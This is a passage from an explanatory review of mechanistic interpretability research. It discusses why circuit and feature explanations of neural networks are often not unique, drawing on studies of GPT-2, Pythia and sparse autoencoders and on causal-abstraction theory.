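Each pair of neurons gives the right answer for all four inputs when we set the other pair to zero. The two circuits share no neurons and compute the answer differently. The first checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. The second checks whether a is 1 without b, or b without a. The full network does both and adds the results.

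We can't tell from the weights which pair is "the" circuit, because both meet the definition, as do four other sets of hidden neurons out of the 16 possible. Under a stricter definition, where a circuit had to match the network's output and not just its answer, only the complete set of four neurons would pass. Both pairs would fail because they give ½ where the full network gives 1.

### Counting every explanation

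Méloux and colleagues counted explanations in trained networks. Their first example was a network that had learned XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it for explanations in two ways.

The first way starts with circuits. The researchers listed every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output and ran each one as a separate network. Of these, 85 gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A neuron may allow more than one interpretation. If it outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four pairs of inputs, we can call it an OR gate by counting anything above 0 as "true", or an AND gate by counting only 2 as "true". An interpretation of a whole circuit is valid if each gate's value follows from the values of the gates that feed into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500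 in total.

The second way starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that carries it out. The study took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for mappings from each algorithm's intermediate steps to neurons whose activations could represent them. To test a mapping, it changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. In total, 159 mappings passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

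This second test is much stricter than comparing answers because it changes what happens inside the network, but it still could not distinguish between the two algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues then trained networks on various logic gates and varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer. The table shows the median number of explanations, leaving out networks for which the search found none.

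| Search | 2 neurons per layer | 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting with algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

These numbers can still exaggerate how much the explanations differ. In the made-up network, adding N₃ to the circuit of N₁ and N₂ gives another perfect circuit, even though N₃ isn't needed. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, a smaller disagreement than one about the algorithm itself. But they also found different algorithms, and choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

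The number of explanations fell as networks learned more gates at once, from one gate to four, but did not change significantly from four to six. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, because a network with more tasks should have less spare capacity for each.

### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

Language models are too large for anyone to list all their circuits, but two sufficiently different circuits for the same behaviour are enough to show that its circuit explanation is not unique. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

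GPT-2 consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word separately. Each component can use the output of any component in an earlier layer, which gives about 32,500 possible connections, or edges. A circuit is a subset of these edges.

In Chen and colleagues' main task, the model has to complete sentences such as "After Kevin and Sarah went to the store, Kevin gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Sarah". A circuit passes if it gives Sarah a higher probability than Kevin, so random guessing would be right half the time. They set all the edges outside the circuit to zero, so the circuit has to work by itself. They call such a circuit a "sheaf".

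Their search gives every edge an adjustable probability of being in the circuit. It then changes these probabilities to reduce a total cost, which has three parts:

- the circuit's errors on the task
- the number of edges it is expected to keep
- a charge if the edges left out can still do the task

To find a second circuit, they added a fourth part, the **overlap penalty**, which is proportional to the sum of the probabilities for all the edges in the first circuit. The search therefore avoids reusing an edge from the first circuit unless the edge helps enough to outweigh the penalty.

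The resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both were 100% accurate. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in at least one circuit. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46.

Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. Simply repeating a search can therefore make a circuit look more stable than it is, just as retraining finds only some of the models in a Rashomon set.

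The two circuits differed more in their wiring than in their components. They had 64% of their components in common, but each used about 70% of all the components in the model, so even random selections of that size would have had about 54% in common.

Each circuit works by itself, but neither makes up for the loss of the other in the full model. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. The other circuit must either depend on some of the 96 shared edges or be disrupted by the thousands of edges outside both circuits.

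Other search methods also gave unstable results. One of them, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and removes those that make little difference. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from it by changing only the order in which it checked the attention heads within each layer.

### Eleven edges, then three

Chen and colleagues next ran the search 20 times with the overlap penalty. The resulting circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and about 930 edges. Together they contained 7,382 different edges, only 11 of which appeared in all 20.

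They took this as evidence that the circuits have no meaningful common core. However, 20 random selections of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. A circuit reduced to the 11 shared edges was also still more than 90% accurate.

They then searched for the smallest working part of this core and found a circuit with three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to an attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. The circuit was right 86.7% of the time.

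This circuit includes the connection that determines what information the head passes on, but not the ones that determine which words it takes that from, so the head cannot pick out a particular name from the sentence. The circuit probably just favours the name that appears once over the name that appears twice. This is enough for most test sentences, but it may be only a small part of what the full model does.

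Chen and colleagues also tested whether the three edges were essential, by removing them from the full model and leaving everything else in place.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable, and the table supports this. But the table also shows that the model fails when any two of the three edges are removed. A researcher who removed edges only one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

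When the search could not use any of the three edges, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It did find accurate circuits after Chen and colleagues split the task in two by which name comes first in the sentence. Whether a set of edges is essential can therefore depend on how broadly the researcher defines the behaviour.

### Matching the answer or matching every prediction

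How much the circuits overlap also depends on the test they must pass. Chen and colleagues used another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to favour the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

In the made-up XOR network, many sets of neurons gave the right answers, but only one reproduced the network's outputs. Similarly, a circuit can rank Sarah above Kevin without reproducing the probabilities the model assigns to "him" or "the". Matching all these probabilities requires more edges, which leaves fewer possible circuits.

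But a more stable circuit isn't necessarily a better explanation of the task, because some of the additional shared edges may have nothing to do with choosing a name.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that circuits with little overlap should exist. If there are more ways to choose a thousand edges than distinguishable results on a test, some choices must give nearly the same results. With enough choices, some of the choices with similar results will also share few edges.

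This argument shows that some circuits behave like one another, but it has to assume that they also behave like the full model. It weakens as the test becomes more detailed, because each extra sentence or output multiplies the number of distinguishable results.

### Whether different edges mean different mechanisms

Two circuits can have low overlap whether they work in the same way or differently. In the made-up XOR network, the two circuits used different neurons and different methods. If we replaced N₃ and N₄ with copies of N₁ and N₂, and gave each copy the same output weight as its original, the two circuits would still have no neurons in common, but they would work in exactly the same way.

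Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the differences between circuits often do not matter. They studied a simple copying task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to predict the sixth.

They divided words into four groups by how common they were in the models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the groups. For each of the five conditions, they ran ACDC on three separate samples in each of five Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

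At first, the models seemed to use different circuits for rare and common words. In all five models, circuits from the same word group overlapped more than circuits from different groups. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within groups and 36.6% between them. The difference was small but statistically reliable.

If a circuit's special edges were adapted to its own word group, they should help with that group more than with others. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in three steps:

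1. They started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions.
2. They added the edges that appeared in only one condition, such as the one with the rarest words.
3. They measured how much accuracy improved for that condition and for the other four.

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in their own condition and by 73.3 points in the other conditions, which is 97% as much. The corresponding figure was 81% in the smallest model and between 81% and 97% in the other models.

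They also looked for a shared core. The edges found in all five conditions were not enough, and in the largest model they achieved only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. But the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear every time can hide a shared core, because each run of the search may return a different one of several interchangeable edges. For the same reason, the 11 edges that Chen and colleagues found in all 20 circuits may understate what those circuits have in common.

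Whole circuits transferred better from rare words to common words than the other way round. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer groups were 92% accurate on the two more common groups, while circuits for common words were 72% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

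A smaller study of subject-verb agreement, in which the models chose between "is" and "are", gave similar results for transfer and for the shared core, but the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

### Testing the test

These results mean little unless the method can detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues created a case where they knew a model used two mechanisms.

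Ten small models were trained on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling most of the attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and disabling most of the MLP blocks impaired recall but not copying. This confirmed, before any search for circuits, that the two rules depended on different parts of these six models.

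The method then distinguished the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms when they are this distinct, but mechanisms in a large language model may be harder to tell apart.

Transfer tests also cannot show that two circuits work in the same way, even though they can show that two circuits differ. In the made-up XOR network, both pairs of neurons give the right answer for every possible input, so they would pass any transfer test despite using different methods.

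The case for a single copying mechanism therefore also depends on other evidence. The edges found in all conditions included most of the attention heads already known to do this kind of copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the full model's internal activations on one prompt with those from another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same word group, with almost no difference between the two cases.

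This is good evidence that the models copy rare and common words in the same way. It does not show whether the GPT-2 circuits share a mechanism, because Chen and colleagues did not compare those circuits' intermediate steps in this way. The three-edge circuit probably uses a much simpler method than the full model, while many of the larger circuits may differ only in which interchangeable edges they include.

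### Coarse tests and coarse components

Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that a common way of testing circuits makes them look better than they are. Suppose an attention head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one of them. A strict test keeps only that edge, while a coarser test keeps all 100 because the head is part of the circuit.

They applied both tests to the edges that appeared in all five conditions. The coarser test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest. A researcher who used only the coarser test could wrongly conclude that these edges explain almost all of the behaviour, most of which comes from the edges left out.

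The size of the units in a circuit matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) with circuits made of individual neurons. The comparison covered five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, name prediction and science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of the examples. They then asked two questions:

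- **Consistency:** how much of each example's selection belongs to the task's circuit?
- **Specificity:** does removing a task's own circuit harm that task more than removing the circuit for another task?

| Units | Share of each example's selection in the task circuit (median) | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
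| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The component circuits were consistent mainly because they contained much the same components for every task. In one model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Removing them would harm almost anything the model does, so we learn little about how the model adds from finding them in a circuit for addition. The neuron circuits were much more specific to each task, but most of the important neurons changed from one example to the next. In one model, circuits made of learned features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons, behaved much like the neuron circuits.

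The method for estimating importance affected the circuits even more than the task did. Two methods applied to the same task gave component circuits that overlapped by only 23%, while one of those methods applied to different tasks gave circuits that overlapped by 56%. Researchers who compare circuits from studies that used different methods may mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the behaviours.

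Li and Subramani's results show that a circuit can be important for a task without explaining what is particular to that task. They do not show that these larger models have many faithful circuits for each task, because Li and Subramani mainly measured how much removing a circuit harms performance, not how well the circuit works by itself.

### From small networks to large ones

The most complete evidence comes from the smallest networks. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit only because their networks had so few neurons. They acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

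They also tested a somewhat larger network that had learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, so they examined only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so if the full network has a valid circuit at all, it has at least 3,209.

In their other results, the number of explanations for each behaviour rose with the size of the network but fell with the number of tasks. Large language models have far more neurons and far more tasks, so we cannot tell from these results whether they should have more explanations or fewer.

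In the Pythia models, circuits from repeated runs on the same word group overlapped by 80% in the smallest model and 39% in the largest. The circuits kept 31% of all edges in the smallest model and 3% in the largest, so chance alone would give overlaps of about 18% and 1%. The circuits in the largest model therefore agreed much more than chance would predict, even though most of their edges varied.

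The evidence against a unique circuit in language models is strongest for GPT-2. Chen and colleagues repeated their search on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and found that 20 circuits for the name task shared only 39 of 11,470 edges. But those circuits were right only about 80% of the time, so some of the variation may come from circuits that do not fully capture the behaviour.

None of these studies counted how many different mechanisms a language model uses for one behaviour. That would require grouping circuits by what they compute as well as by which edges they contain.

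## Stating the assumptions that would make a network explanation unique

Many circuits can fit a network even when researchers have full access to it, so they need a version of the identification check that economists and biologists run on their models' equations. To apply it, they first have to state exactly what an explanation must do.

### Questions, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as something researchers estimate, like the slope of a demand curve. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for how many they ran. Interpretation methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with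 random weights.

In this framework, three choices define an explanatory task:

- **The questions** the explanation must answer, and how much each one counts. We might ask what the network outputs on ordinary inputs, or what it would output if we set one neuron to 1.
- **The class of explanations** allowed, such as all subgraphs of the network.
- **The measure of error**, such as the share of wrong answers.

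The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest average error. Researchers may agree to ignore harmless differences between explanations, as economists do when they fix the scale of an equation.

Uniqueness therefore depends on the task as well as the network. The circuits in GPT-2, for example, were more alike under a stricter measure of error. Uniqueness can also vary between inputs. Yavuz found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a language model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

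The framework doesn't stop researchers from choosing a task that favours their preferred explanation. If they compare only two algorithms and one fits better, they have assumed that the network uses one of the two. The framework requires them to report that choice so readers don't mistake it for a result.

### Weak questions and spare pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why an explanation may not be unique. In **underspecification**, the questions asked about the network are too weak to distinguish between the candidate explanations. In **overdetermination**, the network actually contains several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

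Underspecification mainly affects methods that only observe the network. One such method is to train a **probe**, a small classifier that predicts something from the network's activations, such as whether a film review is positive. Many probes may fit equally well, and a good fit does not show that the network uses the information. The proposed remedy is to restrict the class of probes, for instance to simple ones.

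This may not be enough. The paper tested linear probes on every layer of the language model BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes did much better than random guessing on every layer, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than the same kind of probe did on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

The remedy for overdetermination is to run more tests, usually interventions. Suppose a network's input X is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit keeps some of the neurons and sets the rest to 0. The table compares each circuit's output with the full network's.

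| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | Wrong when X = 1 | Always wrong | Always wrong |
| A only | Right | Right | Wrong when X = 0 |
| B only | Right | Wrong when X = 0 | Right |
| Both | Right | Right | Right |

Without interventions, three circuits match the network's output perfectly. Choosing the smallest still leaves two, one with only A and one with only B. These are symmetric, so no general preference for simplicity can decide between them. If we set A to 1, the full network always outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs X. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the complete circuit passes every test.

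Asking fewer questions never makes an explanation unique. An explanation that answers every question perfectly also answers any subset of them perfectly, so dropping questions can add perfect explanations but cannot rule any out.

An extra intervention is the better remedy when an informative one is available, even if the problem is underspecification. It adds evidence, like measuring the drug in the tissue, while a smaller class adds an assumption, like declaring that no drug leaves the tissue. In a large network, though, some backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, so researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

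### Matching a network to an algorithm

**Causal abstraction** is the theory behind Méloux and colleagues' stricter test, which requires that changing a step of the algorithm have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this idea to define what it means for a system to carry out a computation.

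Consider a task with four numbers. The answer is "yes" if the first pair match and the second pair match, or if neither pair match. One algorithm for it has three steps:

1. Check whether the first two numbers are equal.
2. Check whether the last two numbers are equal.
3. Answer "yes" if the two checks gave the same result.

For the numbers 5, 5, 2, 7, the first check succeeds and the second fails, so the answer is "no". For 1, 4, 3, 3, the first check fails. If we copy that result into the first calculation, both of its checks fail and the answer changes to "yes".

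An **interchange intervention** uses patching to do the same to the network. While the network runs on 5, 5, 2, 7, we replace the activations that represent the first check with those from its run on 1, 4, 3, 3. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should also change to "yes". **Interchange intervention accuracy** is the share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

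Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that passes a version of this test in which each input is 0 or 1. One neuron computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. Their activations are equal only when the inputs are equal, so together they represent the first check.

In most trained networks, the relevant information may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an **alignment map**, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, with some coordinates representing each step of the algorithm. They swap the coordinates that represent one step, convert back to activations and let the network continue. They usually train the map to maximize the accuracy, so the result depends on which maps they allow.

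### An unrestricted map fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow every invertible map, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms. Any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as they do for text.
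- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be grouped to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which copy values from other inputs. Since every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently flexible map can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. It can act as a lookup table, identifying the inputs involved in an intervention and selecting activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

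Philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier. On some early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation if a mapping exists between its states and those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues recall that a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy.

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one by training. On a version of the number-matching task that used groups of four numbers instead of single numbers, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

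They then used the name task from the GPT-2 experiments. The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to pick the answer. Flexible maps matched it to randomly initialised Pythia models with 100% accuracy, although these models could not do the task.

The maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names absent from their training data. On the number-matching task, no map produced a good match for an algorithm that copies the first group of numbers and then computes the answer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their most flexible map was too small for this.

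### What linear maps rule out

Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions, which can rotate or stretch the activations but not bend them. They often justify this with the **linear representation hypothesis**, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations.

Restricting the maps to linear ones makes the test much harder to pass. In the trained number-matching networks, linear maps worked well in the first layers but much less well in the third, while flexible maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own and came close to perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

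These results suggest that a successful linear map reveals something about what the network has learned, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalize this intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may also be doing part of the task. Other studies have found concepts that networks do not store linearly, which a linear map could miss.

### Parasite features

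A linear map can also make two unrelated parts of a network look connected. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting false discovery a **parasite feature**.

Suppose a language model records two numbers, g and s, about a sentence. The number g is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if the subject is a woman. The model writes "is" when s is negative and "are" when s is positive, and it never uses g to choose the verb. Both numbers are −1 for "The man next to the counter", and only g changes, to 1, for "The woman next to the counter".

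Now suppose an alignment map rewrites these numbers as g and s − g. The sentence about the man becomes (−1, 0). If we replace its first coordinate with the woman's, we get (1, 0). We convert back by adding the two coordinates, which gives s = 1, so the model writes "are". The intervention seems to show that gender controls the verb, but the connection comes only from the map, because changing g directly would have left s at −1.

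*Parasite Features* proves that such linear maps exist whenever one direction separates the inputs by some property, another direction steers the output, and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within them. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

The researchers found this gender-to-verb connection in a real Pythia model. Nobody would seriously propose it as an explanation, but their second example was more plausible. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a one, because the ones digits add up to 11, while 18 + 11 = 29 requires no carry. If a model computes the carry as a separate step, copying the result of that step from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

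A published benchmark had proposed this step for Llama 3.1 8B, but rotations had failed to find it. A slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. Three further observations suggest that it had found a parasite:

- Removing the two directions it used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%.
- The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For a genuine feature, the link between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the corresponding directions lined up.
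- The same separation between sums could also be used to change the answer by amounts other than ten.

The removal test is not conclusive by itself, because other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one. But together, the observations are good evidence that the model does not use this feature to add. An alignment could be unique within its class and still be a parasite, just as a false assumption gave a precise but wrong estimate of μ₁.

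### Borrowing econometrics' disclosure norm

Economists still argue about whether particular assumptions are true, but they expect a causal claim to come with its assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers who interpret networks to do the same. They propose five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
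2. Name the identification strategy, meaning the reason the evidence supports that claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how sensitive the results are to it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

A study that patches a circuit in the name task might list three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway involved, that patching does not activate other pathways, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. A high faithfulness score does not establish any of these.

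Lin and Liu first audited ten well-known papers, chosen deliberately and coded by one person. Six discussed some identification assumptions, but none had a section on them or fully tested any. Five used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and another three did so in part.

Two people then coded 30 papers. They again found no dedicated sections, and they judged that 19 to 26 of the papers, depending on how disagreements were resolved, gave a validation score instead of an argument about identification. They agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

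Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to recognise. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract rarely shows whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 abstracts is weak evidence that the papers lack one. Most of the evidence that such sections are missing comes from the ten papers in the first audit. The proposal does not depend on these counts, since readers need to know a claim's assumptions however many papers omit them.

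### How much uniqueness a claim needs

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on matching each claim to its evidence. They ask researchers to state the quantity they want to know, the interventions they can perform, and the explanations those interventions cannot distinguish.

Suppose we want to know why a model refuses some requests. We could ask whether certain activations predict refusal, whether changing them makes refusal more common, or whether the model would have refused a particular request if those activations had been different. Evidence that answers one question may not answer the next. Patching can show that changing a component is enough to change the output, but not that the component is necessary or that changing no other component would have the same effect.

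In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed. This count depends on how readers understand words such as "encodes", which researchers do not always mean causally.

Joshi and colleagues also point out that some uses require less uniqueness than others. Steering a model's behaviour may only require finding the group of coordinates that represents a concept, while editing a single fact may require finding the individual coordinates.

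*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves which changes of coordinates preserve causal explanations based on groups of coordinates, called blocks. If each block represents one concept, we can rewrite the coordinates inside a block in any reversible way, or reorder them, without changing the effect of intervening on the whole block. Any other rewriting invalidates at least one possible explanation based on those blocks. Researchers can therefore interpret a whole block even if its separate coordinates have no fixed meaning. The theorem takes the blocks as given, so it does not show that a method has found the right ones.

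*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives conditions under which a hidden factor is unique except for its scale and zero point, much as the same temperature can be expressed in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

### Which restrictions have independent support

Koopmans and Reiersol warned against assumptions that serve only to produce a unique answer, and their warning applies to networks too. Some restrictions are easy to defend. For example, researchers can confirm from a network's design that a component cannot affect an earlier layer during the same pass.

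A preference for the smallest circuit has no such support. Any finite list of circuits has a smallest member regardless of how the network works, so finding one is not evidence that the network uses it. In the example with neurons A and B, this preference would hide one of two working pathways. Researchers can still choose a small circuit because it is easier to understand, as long as they do not present it as the only mechanism.

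Researchers are justified in limiting the search to a few candidate algorithms only if they have reason to rule out the others. Without such a reason, they can conclude only that the algorithm they selected is the best of those they tried.

Linear maps are an intermediate case. Restricting the map to be linear can fail, as it did in the third layer of the number-matching networks and early in Pythia's training. Success is some evidence for a linear explanation, but parasite features show that it isn't enough to establish one. Researchers can look for separate support by testing the map on new kinds of input, removing the directions it uses, and checking whether the direction that separates inputs also changes outputs.

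### Training a network to fit its explanation

Developers can also make a restriction true by building it into the network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026).

Just before its output layer, Steerling-8B has a component that represents concepts. The model's score for each possible word is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that no concept explains. If a concept adds 2 to the score for "goal", removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 2. Researchers don't need to search for an alignment map because the model already uses these concepts to compute its output.

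The developers labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with over 33,000 concepts, so that the model could learn what each concept should represent. They also trained the model on text with masked words, so hiding a word to test whether it matters does not put the model in an unfamiliar situation. Retraining would change the weights but not the list of concepts or the way they add up.

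In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, adding concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B performed within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

This design shows exactly how much each concept contributed to a word's score, but it does not explain how the network decided which concepts were present. The concept component contains only 4% of the parameters, and the layers before it could still have many circuit explanations. The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be exact, but a reader who relied on the label would misunderstand what the model had used.

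## Finding what all explanations of a network share

The blood measurements in the drug model could not determine four separate rates, but they determined three combinations of them. Researchers can similarly try to find what all explanations of a network share, instead of choosing one. The edges shared by most Pythia circuits were one example, but researchers have also looked for shared structure in weights, activations and whole computations.

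### Weights that can change without any effect

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose a hidden unit takes inputs a and b and adds this amount to the output:

3 × max(0, 2a − b + 1)

If we double the incoming weights and the bias (the constant 1) and halve the outgoing weight, we get 1.5 × max(0, 4a − 2b + 2). This equals the original expression for every a and b, so the weight on a could be 2, 4 or any other positive number. The product of this weight and the outgoing weight is 6 in both versions, so it is an identifiable combination, at least with respect to rescaling.

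We can also reorder the units in a layer without changing the function the network computes, as long as each unit keeps its own weights. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders.

The weights of a trained network are one of infinitely many equivalent sets, and we can't learn anything about how the network works from the size of a single weight alone.

Most interventions on activations avoid this problem. Doubling the incoming weights doubles the unit's activation on every input, and so doubles its average activation too. Ablating or patching the unit therefore has the same effect in both versions. But setting its activation to 1 adds 3 to the output in the first version and 1.5 in the second.

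Researchers can remove both ambiguities by ignoring the order of the units and fixing each unit's scale. These steps are harmless, like setting one coefficient of a demand equation to 1.

### Features that depend on the random seed

Because single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things, many researchers rewrite a layer's activations before interpreting them. A **sparse autoencoder** is a small additional network that learns to do this. Its encoder takes the list of activations h and calculates an amount z for each of thousands of learned features, most of which get zero. Its decoder then multiplies each amount by that feature's direction e and adds the results:

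h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + …

where b is a constant. Training makes this sum close to h while keeping the number of active features small.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the features an autoencoder learns depend on the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. They trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, and then paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees) in both the encoder and the decoder.

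Two autoencoders trained on a small Pythia model, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had clear explanations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could easily take such a feature for one of the network's basic concepts.

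### Different features, same subspace

Two autoencoders can disagree on every feature and still describe the activations equally well. Suppose part of a layer's activation is the vector (3, 6, 6). One autoencoder has three features that point along the axes, and gives them the amounts 3, 6 and 6. Another has these features:

- (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), with amount 4
- (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), with amount 4
- (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), with amount 7

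These also add up to (3, 6, 6). No feature of the second autoencoder matches one of the first, since the highest cosine similarity between them is 0.67, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Both also use three features, so preferring fewer active features doesn't help us choose between them here.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds, each with 16,384 features, and compared only decoder directions to check how often each feature reappeared in the other autoencoders. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

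They then used the main directions spanned by one autoencoder's unstable features to describe the unstable features of another. This worked almost as well as using the second autoencoder's own directions, which suggests that the two sets of features covered nearly the same space even though the individual features differed.

A simulation with known features showed how this can happen. The true features were 80 directions spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more within a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a feature found in the plane with one seed reappeared with another only about 25% of the time.

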